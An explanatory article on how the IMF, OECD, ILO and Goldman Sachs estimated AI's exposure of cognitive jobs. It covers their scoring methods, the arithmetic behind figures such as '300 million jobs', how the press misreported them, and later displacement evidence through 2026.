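# How the IMF, ILO, OECD and Goldman Sachs assessed AI's threat to cognitive jobs

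## How researchers estimate which jobs AI could affect

Economists who study AI's effect on jobs usually begin by measuring exposure, the overlap between what AI can do and what a job requires. High exposure can mean that workers will lose the job or that AI will help them do it better. Four of the most quoted estimates appeared between March 2023 and January 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They drew attention largely because of what they implied for cognitive jobs, which consist mostly of handling information, making judgments, writing or calculating.

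In March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In July the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, placed 27% of jobs in the occupations at highest risk of automation. In August the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, found that clerical work was the only broad occupational group highly exposed. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, January 2024), a note by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), classed almost 40% of employment worldwide as exposed.

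*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, rated 47% of US employment as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It did not forecast how many jobs would be lost. The magazine New Statesman called the 47% figure a "startling prediction", but Osborne and Frey protested in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that it "wasn't even a prediction".

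### Why AI changed the question

For most of the computer age, the vulnerable jobs were those full of routine tasks, whose steps can be written down as rules. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gave the standard account, in which computers replace people in routine work, whether manual or mental, and make people more productive at non-routine work, which needs judgement or adaptation.

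On this account, office work has always been vulnerable to automation. Osborne and Frey cite 1960 case studies by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in which a little over 80% of the employees affected by new machines had routine jobs such as checking and filing records, computing or keypunching. Many routine office and factory jobs were middle-skill, and the share of middle-skill jobs shrank as computers spread, while professionals and managers mostly gained.

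AI weakens that protection because machine-learning systems find patterns in data without anyone having to spell out the rules first. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, gives credit scoring, legal assistance and medical diagnosis as examples of work that people once thought machines couldn't do. On the measure Green uses, AI advanced most between 2010 and 2015 in information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed, and least in abilities that depend on strength. The most exposed occupations were therefore business professionals, managers, chief executives, scientists and engineers, and the least exposed were cleaners, farm labourers and food preparation assistants. Those data predate ChatGPT, but Green found that the first estimates to account for large language models, the technology behind it, gave a similar ranking.

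The link between an occupation's wage and its estimated exposure has reversed. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), an ILO brief on how to read these measures, reports a correlation of −0.56 between wages and Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings, so low-paid jobs look most at risk. For an AI index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, the correlation is +0.54, so better-paid jobs tend to score higher. The change partly reflects new technology and partly the beliefs of the people doing the scoring. The experts behind the 2013 ratings assumed that machines would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine cognitive tasks. The ILO now judges that they underestimated what generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would be able to do.

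### From a list of tasks to a percentage

Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_, reviewed 19 studies of AI and work. Most of the studies defined AI, scored the parts of a job against that definition, and combined those scores into one for the whole occupation. To estimate national or global exposure, researchers then multiply each occupation's score by the number of people in it.

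Researchers break an occupation down into either the tasks people do or the abilities it demands. They usually take these from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and abilities required in nearly 1,000 occupations. It contains about 20,000 task statements, and ratings of how important each ability is to a job and how much of it the job needs. Most of this information comes from surveys of workers and occupational experts. Putka and colleagues found that 16 of the 19 studies they reviewed used O*NET in some way.

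Scoring tasks requires judgement. Some researchers ask experts or members of the public what AI can do. Others compare the wording of patents with task descriptions, and the newest studies use a language model to do the scoring. The ILO warns that experts may be too optimistic about progress, that patents record inventions that may never reach a workplace, and that a model's scores may overstate its own abilities. Results also depend on how a study defines exposure. In a widely used study, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half, so an exposed task may still need a person to do part of it.

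Researchers then average the scores within each occupation, usually giving more weight to the most important parts of the job. A lawyer's score should depend more on legal analysis than on booking meeting rooms.

Researchers use employment figures to convert the occupational scores into a share of jobs. To compare countries, they generally match the American job titles to ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which sorts 436 detailed occupations into broader groups. This assumes that a job has much the same content everywhere. Green cites research that found an average correlation of 0.80 between the American skill scores and comparable measures from surveys elsewhere, which supports this assumption for the countries surveyed, most of them in Europe. The ILO is more doubtful about developing countries, where the same job title can cover quite different work, and this makes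 worldwide percentages less certain too.

### The AIOE index

The IMF's staff built their estimate on the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) index, which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) describe in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. They chose ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged how each application related to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning or finger dexterity. Each pairing received a score between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so an ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.

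The occupation's score is a weighted average of those totals:

$$\text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

Here $A_j$ is the exposure of ability $j$, $L_{jk}$ is the level of that ability that occupation $k$ requires, and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance to that occupation. The denominator keeps occupations from scoring high merely because they need many abilities. Dividing by it moved physicists from fourth place to 61st. Surgeons fell from third to 387th, close to the middle, because surgery also draws heavily on physical and sensory abilities.

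Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries top the list, while dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers are at the bottom. Smaller differences deserve less trust because they can depend on a small share of a job's requirements. Accountants rank at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th, although both are desk jobs and cognitive abilities make up 80% of the requirements in each. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the other 20%, which is mostly sensory for accountants and more physical for the technicians.

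Finally, they rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across occupations. The index can therefore rank occupations but cannot show what share of anyone's work AI could do. If AI's link to every ability doubled in strength, each occupation's score would stay the same. The scale also has no natural point at which an occupation becomes "exposed", so anyone counting exposed jobs has to choose a cut-off.

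The index also doesn't predict how exposure will affect workers. Felten and colleagues say they are "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor". Judges rank sixth and procurement clerks seventh, though few people would expect AI to affect those two occupations in the same way.

### One set of scores, several headlines

Even when scores do measure a share of work, the headline figure depends on what the researcher counts. For example, an imaginary economy might have four occupations of equal size, in which AI could do 60%, 30%, 20% and 0% of the work.

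| Invented example: what the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all work exposed | 27.5% |
| Share of jobs with some exposure | 75% |
| Share of jobs at least half exposed | 25% |

The first result is the simple average of the four scores. The second counts three of the four occupations, and the third counts only one. A newspaper could use the same scores to report that AI threatens three-quarters of jobs or one-quarter of them. The 27.5% is an amount of work spread over three occupations. It would equal 27.5% of jobs only if employers could combine all the exposed hours into whole jobs and cut those jobs.

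Another method is to rank the occupations by score and label the top half "highly exposed." The result is 50%, and it would stay at 50% even if all four scores were cut in half. The share of work exposed would then drop to 13.75%, and no job would still be at least half exposed.

The mix of jobs also affects the estimates. Suppose a second invented country has the same four occupations with the original scores, but 70% of its workers are in the unexposed occupation and 10% are in each of the others. Only 11% of its work is exposed, and only 30% of its jobs have any exposure, even though AI is just as capable there. Differences like this between rich and poor countries can come entirely from their mix of jobs.

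### Between exposure and job loss

Even if the scores are right and employers give the exposed tasks to AI, employment could rise or fall. Economists separate three effects, following work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and Green illustrates them using a warehouse as an example.

A warehouse picker reads an order, walks to the shelves and collects the goods. If the firm installs an AI system that brings the shelves to the picker, it needs fewer pickers. This is the displacement effect, in which AI does work that people used to do and some of them lose their jobs, though they may find others.

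The system also makes each order cheaper to fill. If the firm lowers its prices and customers buy more, it may hire more packers and forklift drivers, whose tasks the system does not perform. Customers may also spend the money they save on other things. Economists call this the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much of the saving reaches customers and how strongly they respond to lower prices. A firm that keeps the saving as profit, or sells something people already have enough of, will create few jobs this way.

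Third, someone has to monitor, maintain and improve the moving shelves. Economists call this the reinstatement effect because new tasks like these bring labour back into production, though the former picker won't necessarily get the maintenance job.

Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The balance can therefore shift from one period to another, so it is only modestly reassuring that earlier machines left plenty of work for people.

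The early evidence on AI itself was mixed. Green found only two studies that tried to separate displacement from the productivity effect, and in both, displacement was the stronger effect. In one, stock analysts, who do highly skilled cognitive work, were more likely to leave the profession if they covered companies with a lot of public data, which AI can process easily. In the other, US firms more exposed to AI advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills, but the researchers detected no effect on total employment. Both studies were done before ChatGPT, when few firms used AI.

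Exposure scores leave out other factors that affect whether AI takes over a worker's tasks. The worker may cost less than the AI system, or a regulator may insist on a human decision. Putka and colleagues add that people also do things outside their listed tasks that keep an organisation running. They expect AI to have less effect on this work, and they think existing studies may overstate how much of a job AI can take over.

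The scores can also miss job losses because they describe jobs as they are now. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned typebars, aligned keys and repaired ribbon mechanisms. Their jobs disappeared when offices switched from typewriters to personal computers, even though nobody had built a robot to do that work.

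## Goldman Sachs: the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs

The figure of 300 million comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, published with colleagues on 26 March 2023. Joseph Briggs, who has led much of the bank's later work on AI and jobs, wrote the analysis with Devesh Kodnani. They estimated how much work AI could take over mainly to calculate how much more the world economy might produce.

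### From 13 activities to a quarter of US work

O*NET rates each occupation on a few dozen broad work activities. Hatzius and colleagues used 39 of them and judged, from earlier writing on the likely uses of generative AI, that AI could automate 13. Most of the 13 are office work, such as processing and analysing information, checking that documents comply with rules, scheduling, keeping records and handling administration.

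O*NET also rates how demanding each activity is in a given job, on a scale from 1 to 7. For their main estimate, the economists assumed that AI could manage anything on their list up to level 4. In O*NET's examples for "getting information", that includes following a standard blueprint (level 2) and reviewing a budget (level 4), but not studying international tax laws (level 6).

For each occupation, Goldman Sachs's economists calculated what share of the workload AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations whose workers spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour.

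The economists found that about two-thirds of US occupations were at least partly exposed to automation by AI, and that in most of those AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work. After weighting each occupation by its number of workers, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter of all US work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work, 35% in business and finance and 32% in management, compared with 6% in construction and 4% in installation and repair. In the euro area, they estimated that 24% of work was exposed overall and 45% among clerical workers.

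Hatzius and colleagues called their estimate relatively conservative and charted it beside earlier ones, including Frey and Osborne's 47%. They attributed the gap mainly to their narrower focus on generative AI, since some of the other studies included robots. Another difference is that Frey and Osborne counted all the jobs in occupations they rated as high-risk, while the Goldman economists added up portions of jobs, so the lower number doesn't necessarily reflect a milder view of AI.

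### The arithmetic of 300 million

The economists estimated a world figure by extending the US and European results to other countries, adjusting for each country's mix of industries. They assumed that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies. They concluded that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, and that this could expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". That figure is a total amount of work, spread over the jobs of far more than 300 million people.

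The two world figures are also hard to reconcile. If 300 million is 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion, which is roughly half of world employment. Eighteen percent of all the world's workers would be about 600 million. The report's text gives no employment total that would explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the 300 million covers fewer countries. Information Age's *The jobs most affected by generative AI*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes the 300 million as workers "across major economies". Excluding farm workers in emerging economies would also lower the total, though not by half. Counting part-time workers as fractions of a job would lower it too. Without the base, the 300 million is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The 25% for the United States is easier to trace to its assumptions.

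### How many jobs AI might replace

Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to eliminate only some exposed jobs. For illustration, they assumed that AI would probably replace a job if at least 50% of its weighted tasks were exposed, would complement the worker if 10% to 49% were, and would have no effect below 10%. On these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of US jobs, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The replaced jobs, roughly 12 million, would be mostly in administrative and legal work.

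Goldman Sachs offered no evidence that jobs disappear once AI can do half their tasks, and the 50% cut-off greatly affects how office jobs are classified. AI could do an average of 46% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, so many of them probably fall just below the cut-off. Lowering it to 40% would move those jobs from the complemented group to the replaced one.

Which tasks AI takes over may also matter more than how many, as Neil Thompson of MIT argued on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026. Spell-checking software took over the least expert part of a proofreader's job. Fewer people could do the work that remained, and those who could were paid more. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes. Many more people could then drive for a living, and wages fell. A rule based only on the share of tasks taken over would miss this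 difference.

### What happens if AI is better than level 4

The economists repeated their calculations for weaker and stronger AI. They also estimated how much each version would add to annual growth in US labour productivity (output per hour of work).

| Assumed ability of AI | US work exposed | Added productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 |
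| Slightly weaker | 20% | 0.8 |
| Main estimate (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 |
| Slightly stronger | 26% | 2.4 |
| Much stronger (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 |
| AI combined with robots | 35% | no estimate |

Assuming AI is two levels weaker lowers the exposed share by 11 points, but assuming it is two levels stronger raises it by only two. This is mostly because the list of activities seems to have stayed at 13 however capable the economists assumed AI to be. For example, an office manager might have ten equally important activities, six of them on the list. If five of those six are at level 4 or below, AI can do 50% of the job. Stronger AI can do at most 60%, because the other four activities are not on the list. Only the scenario with robots raises the share well above 27%, because it adds back physical and outdoor jobs.

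The list of 13 leaves out three O*NET activities that matter a great deal in cognitive jobs: thinking creatively, making decisions and solving problems, and working with computers, which includes writing software. As a result, computer and mathematical jobs came out at 29%, slightly below sales jobs. Yet in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong put computer programmers among the workers at highest risk of displacement.

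The 27% therefore depends on what the economists chose to count, and it is not a ceiling for the models of 2026. These are far more capable than the models of early 2023, and they write software and do other work that the list omits. A new list would probably raise the exposed share, mostly in cognitive jobs if physical ones stayed excluded. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?*, published in March 2026, still repeats both the 300 million and the 25%.

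The last column of the table also suggests that the exposed share poorly predicts the effect of better AI. Assuming slightly stronger AI than in the main estimate adds one percentage point to exposure but raises the productivity boost by more than half. Hatzius and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a small rise in average exposure moves many office jobs above the 50% threshold, where the model counts them as replaced.

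### Growth and re-employment

All of this depended on whether generative AI "delivers on its promised capabilities". If it did, the economists thought widespread adoption could raise annual US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, roughly doubling its recent pace. World GDP would end up 7% higher, a gain of almost $7 trillion a year. They considered these gains too uncertain to include in the bank's regular forecasts.

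The growth estimate assumes that the 7% of workers whom AI replaces in the illustrative split lose their jobs, and that most of them find new ones that are only slightly less productive. Most of the gain, however, comes from people who stay in their jobs and get more done. With no displacement, the boost would still be 1.2 points a year. Timing affects the estimate more than displacement does. If the gains took 30 years instead of ten, the yearly boost would be only a third as large. The electric motor and the personal computer each took about 20 years to produce a productivity boom.

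Hatzius and colleagues supported the assumption about re-employment with research by the economist David Autor and others, who found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This shows that the economy created plenty of new work over 80 years, but not that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. The Goldman economists also acknowledged that if AI follows the recent pattern Acemoglu and Restrepo found, it could reduce the demand for labour in the near term.

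### How exposure became job losses

Goldman Sachs wrote in its public summary that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs. Some journalists also distinguished automation from layoffs. Toh's CNN article, *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI*, reported that AI could automate the jobs "in some way" and quoted the economists' view that it would complement most workers. But it misreported the growth estimate as 7% "annually over a 10-year period", which would nearly double the world economy.

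Within days, others reported exposure as job loss. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, told its members that the economists predicted that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated". Silicon Republic's headline was similar: *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023). Digital Trends wrote that 300 million jobs "could be lost" and that this was as much as 18% of the global workforce, but that percentage is too high for 300 million jobs.

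The misreading was still appearing more than two years later, when the financial site 24/7 Wall St. published *Goldman Sachs Is Saying 300m Jobs Will Be Lost to AI* (Smith, 2025), a title that dropped even the word "could". Goldman Sachs has also used looser wording itself. In March 2026 it wrote that "300 million jobs globally are exposed", omitting "the equivalent of" and so turning an amount of work into a number of jobs.

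### From exposure to displacement

In August 2025 the bank's economists Briggs and Dong estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of US workers if companies adopt it widely, or 3% to 14% under other assumptions. If only the existing uses of AI spread across the economy, 2.5% of jobs would be at risk. They expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point during the transition, and noted that in the past such increases had faded within two years.

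The 6–7% is close to the 7% from 2023, but the economists calculated it differently. Fortune (2026) reported in January that they started from a forecast that AI would raise US labour productivity by 15%. They then used the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses to estimate how many workers AI would displace.

By June 2026 Briggs had raised the estimate to about 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years, while the productivity forecast was still 15%. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the bank had switched from measuring the "stock" of unemployed people to the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. If AI displaced 100 workers a month and each took three months to find another job, the flow over a year would be 1,200 workers, though only 300 would be unemployed at any one time.

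In its new method, Goldman Sachs assumes that each 1% gain in productivity from technology raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5% to 0.6% over the next two years. For a 15% gain, multiplication gives 7.5% to 9%, close to the published figure. The estimate therefore rose from 6–7% because the bank changed what it counts, and Briggs did not need to assume that AI had become more powerful or companies more eager to replace people. PYMNTS wrote in its headline that AI will "eliminate" 15 million jobs, whereas Briggs spoke of workers moving to new ones.

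The 15% comes from the 2023 report, which estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years. The later displacement estimates therefore rely on a judgement of AI's ability made in the month GPT-4 came out. If AI instead added 2.9 points a year, as in the report's strongest scenario, the same multiplication would put displacement at roughly 15% to 17%. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the 9% depends on AI being about as useful as the economists first supposed.

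### Will displaced workers find new jobs?

Briggs expects the economy to absorb the 15 million. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, he pointed out that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. If AI sped up job creation by 5%, that would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough over the decade for everyone displaced. He therefore expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point in any given year.

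Daron Acemoglu, who appeared on the same podcast, replied that no law of economics makes job creation keep up with job destruction. He expected net losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years, with routine cognitive work such as customer service and back-office jobs most at risk. Over 10 to 15 years, he feared larger losses if companies kept investing in AI that replaces workers rather than helps them.

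Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, has noted that the US needs more cleaners, home health workers, electricians and construction workers, but that people displaced from knowledge industries may be poorly suited to these jobs. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that displaced workers were already taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and older were worst affected.

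Briggs's estimate for unemployment also depends on job losses being spread fairly evenly over ten years, and his own later research makes that less likely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes an October note in which Briggs kept the figure at up to 9% and added that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3%. Briggs found that, over several decades, companies automated routine jobs mostly during recessions. The share of Americans in such jobs fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If AI follows the same pattern, many of the losses could come at once, when other employers are also cutting back.

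### The losses so far

The effects the bank has measured are much smaller than its forecasts. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026), the economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by a net total of about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage point. Peng used an index of complementarity from IMF economists to separate jobs in which AI replaces people from those in which it helps them, and found that the jobs it helps had grown by about 9,000 a month. That implies a loss of about 25,000 a month in the jobs where it replaces people, which include telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors.

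Peng thought the true net loss was probably smaller, because the estimate did not fully count hiring for data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity. By June the monthly drag had narrowed to about 11,000, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

No wave of layoffs followed. In the bank's November outlook, its economists expected one more year of low hiring and few layoffs "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). According to the bank's latest count, reported in December, companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, only about 1,200 of them in the final month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which may matter more than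 layoffs for young people looking for a first office job.

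## The OECD and the ILO: which cognitive jobs are at risk

In the OECD's 2023 *Employment Outlook*, published four months after Goldman Sachs's estimate, Green reported two measures that rank cognitive jobs very differently. Managers and professionals are among the workers most exposed to AI on the AIOE index. But managers are among the least at risk of automation on the measure behind the 27% figure, which places the most threatened jobs in construction, mining, farming, fishing and forestry.

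### The OECD's 27%

Lassébie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, asked AI experts how easily technology could replicate 98 skills and abilities. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, weighting skills by their importance to it. The experts considered robots and other automation technologies as well as AI, which helps explain why physical jobs rank so high. They thought technology could also replicate several advanced cognitive skills, but not all the skills that highly skilled jobs require.

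The 27% is the share of workers in the riskiest quarter of occupations. Because it depends on how occupations rank against each other, it is a poor measure of how capable the technology is. It is more useful for comparing countries, and is highest in Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Lassébie and Quintini found that even in the riskiest occupations, only 18% to 27% of the required skills were highly automatable, and they did not expect these jobs to disappear completely.

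People still quote the 27% as a figure about AI. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE (2026), cited it in a passage on AI and employment. In the next sentence of its draft resolution, the committee notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those are largely different jobs from the ones counted in the 27%.

Before generative AI, OECD surveys of employers and workers showed few job losses from AI, as did most of the early studies that Green reviewed. Firms that needed fewer people mostly waited for staff to retire or resign, as a Canadian car-parts maker did after AI took over cutting its metal moulds.

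The OECD's newer evidence does cover generative AI, and job losses still look small. In June 2026 the OECD saw "no signs of widespread labour displacement" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OECD warns of 'scarring effects,' recession scenarios*). The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December, draws on surveys in 14 countries. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, and most did not expect it to cause any soon, though many workers remained worried. The risk seemed greater for early-career and low-skilled workers and at large employers.

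### How GPT-4 scored the world's jobs

The ILO's researchers considered only generative AI, and used it to do the scoring. In *Generative AI and jobs* (August 2023), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond predicted that the technology's "overwhelming effect" would be to augment occupations rather than automate them, meaning that AI would take over or speed up some tasks while a person still did the job.

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) describe the method behind this result in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the journal version of the study. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, the 3,123 distinct tasks listed in ISCO-08 one at a time and asked it to rate each task's potential for automation from 0 to 1. They were encouraged by Eloundou and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 and human experts gave American job tasks similar ratings. That agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, since the model and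 the experts could both overestimate the potential for automation.

GPT-4 rated 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed. In every other broad group, including managers and professionals, it rated only 1% to 4% of tasks as highly exposed and at most 25% as moderately exposed. Gmyrek and colleagues thought the gap was striking even if the margins of error were large.

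### The rule for automation and augmentation

To separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might assist, the researchers calculated two numbers for each occupation. One was the mean of its task scores, $\mu$. The other was their standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how widely the scores vary. The rule was:

$$\text{automation potential if } \mu>0.6 \text{ and } \mu-\sigma>0.5$$

$$\text{augmentation potential if } \mu<0.4 \text{ and } \mu+\sigma>0.5$$

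For example, an imaginary invoice clerk has four tasks that score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves 0.63, so the job has automation potential. An imaginary building inspector has one task, writing reports, that scores 0.8, and three that score 0.2 because they involve visiting sites. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.26. Adding them gives 0.61, so the job has augmentation potential.

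Many occupations meet neither test. The researchers treated those with low scores that varied little as unaffected. They called another group "the big unknown" because its scores were too high or too mixed to place it on either side. This group contains 553 million workers, or 16.2% of world employment.

That is more than the 13% of workers in the augmentation group and the 2.3% in the automation group. In the slide presentation *Generative AI and jobs*, Berg (2024) emphasised that six times as many jobs could be augmented or transformed as automated, but this ratio omits the big unknown. If AI replaced everyone in that group, automation would affect 18.5% of workers and augmentation 13%. The prediction that augmentation will dominate therefore depends heavily on what happens to the jobs the rule could not classify.

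### Does a wide spread of scores mean that AI will help?

The rule also assumes that AI will help workers whose tasks have very different scores. This may often be true, but the scores don't show it. ISCO-08 does not record how much time each task takes, so every task counts equally. If the building inspector spends four days a week writing reports, AI could do most of the work and the employer might need far fewer inspectors. The rule would still classify the job as having augmentation potential.

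The revised scores in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) give car, taxi and van drivers a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The sum is 0.51, just enough to put them in the category that replaced augmentation. General practitioners have almost the same mean, 0.29, but count as "not exposed" because their standard deviation is only 0.10. Neither the mean nor the standard deviation measures whether AI would raise a driver's pay or, as satellite navigation did, make it easier for others to compete for the work.

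Workers who keep their jobs may also find them less pleasant. The ILO wrote of potential changes to job quality, particularly in how hard people work and how much freedom they have, and these could be for the worse. Berg's presentation quotes a worker who could have solved many callers' problems, but whose employer no longer let staff modify equipment or processes. The UN's social affairs department summarised the ILO's 2023 study more optimistically, under the headline *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs rather than destroy them*.

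### Who holds the exposed jobs

In high-income countries, 5.5% of jobs have automation potential, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. The share is higher because more people there do clerical work. The gap is much smaller for jobs with augmentation potential, at 13.4% against 10.4%.

Women hold many of the world's clerical jobs, so they are more exposed than men. Worldwide, 3.7% of employed women and 1.4% of employed men have jobs with automation potential. In high-income countries the shares are 7.8% and 2.9%.

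The low figure for poor countries may be less reassuring than it looks. As countries grow richer, more of their people usually move into clerical and professional work. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could take over some of this work before poorer countries create the jobs. Women would lose most from these "missing jobs", which would not appear in counts of layoffs.

### Is the estimate an upper bound?

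The ILO researchers regard their figures as an upper limit on the jobs AI could affect, because they assumed that employers everywhere would adopt it fully. They also scored every task as if the worker were in a high-income country. But about 2.7 billion people had no internet access in 2022, and almost half of registered firms in developing countries had power cuts. Where wages are low, AI may also cost more than the workers it would replace. The researchers also suspected that GPT-4 overestimated how easily employers could put AI to use.

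In the 2025 revision, Gmyrek and colleagues added that people may not accept AI even where it works. Few viewers may want an avatar to read the evening news, and a bank may prefer a human to approve mortgages. Berg states in slides that the real impact "will be much less" than the estimates.

These are good reasons to expect slow adoption, especially in poor countries. But they justify treating the 2023 estimate as an upper bound only for the AI of 2023. The researchers did not try to predict better models, and the systems of 2026 can do much more.

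Job losses could also exceed the figure for automation, because employers can cut staff without automating whole jobs. If AI did a third of the work of nine bookkeepers, and the amount of bookkeeping stayed the same, six could do the rest. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge that partial automation could reduce demand for workers in the more exposed occupations.

Automating some of a job's tasks could also increase demand for the people who do it. When cash machines took over routine withdrawals in the 1990s, bank branches became cheaper to run, so American banks opened more of them. They needed more tellers, who spent more of their time advising customers. The ILO's scores do not show whether the same would happen to bookkeepers.

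### The 2025 revision

For the revision, the ILO worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, and included human judgement in the scoring. Poland's classification of occupations lists almost 30,000 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08. The researchers chose 2,861 of them and asked 1,640 people working in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group.

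Experts on labour markets then reviewed 608 of the scores. The researchers did not require them to be AI specialists, because they thought specialists tended to overstate what technology could do in a workplace. Where the workers and the experts disagreed, two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini, proposed a compromise. For welding, the workers' average was 0.43, but the final score matched the experts' 0.05. For drawing up a household budget, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

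The same two models scored the rest of the sample, using the reviewed tasks as examples, and the researchers averaged their results. GPT-4o then rated the ISCO-08 tasks, using the finished sample as a guide. The researchers manually checked 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since 2023, and discussed the 64 on which they still disagreed.

This method is more careful than asking GPT-4 alone, but the workers surveyed had limited knowledge of the subject. Half had never used generative AI and another quarter used it rarely. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing similar work. The reliability of the scores therefore depends heavily on the experts and the two models.

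The researchers sorted exposed occupations into four levels, replacing the earlier categories of "automation", "augmentation" and "the big unknown". The test for the top level is almost the same as the one for the old automation category, so the two are roughly comparable.

| Share of employment | Automation potential, 2023 | Top exposure level, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Women worldwide | 3.7% | 4.7% |
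| Men worldwide | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Women in high-income countries | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Men in high-income countries | 2.9% | 3.5% |

About a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations at one of the four exposure levels. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

The top level grew even though the researchers lowered many clerical scores. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments as high as 0.9. After people had used these tools at work for two years, the researchers concluded that such tasks still took considerable human effort. But the scores within each occupation also became more alike, and an occupation qualifies for the top level more easily when its scores vary less. General office clerks, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, only just qualify. Secretaries have the same standard deviation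 but a mean of 0.58, so they fall into the level below.

Total exposure, however, fell from 31.5% of world employment in the three 2023 groups to about 24% in the four 2025 levels. AI improved greatly between the two studies, so the drop must come from the new scores and categories. Small changes in these percentages are therefore not reliable evidence of changes in what AI can do.

The top level still consists mostly of clerical jobs, such as data entry clerks, typists, and bookkeeping and payroll clerks. Financial analysts and web developers have joined them. Scores also rose for translators, application programmers and investment advisers, who are one level below. The researchers attribute the increases partly to AI's new ability to work with images and sound, use software and carry out multi-step tasks.

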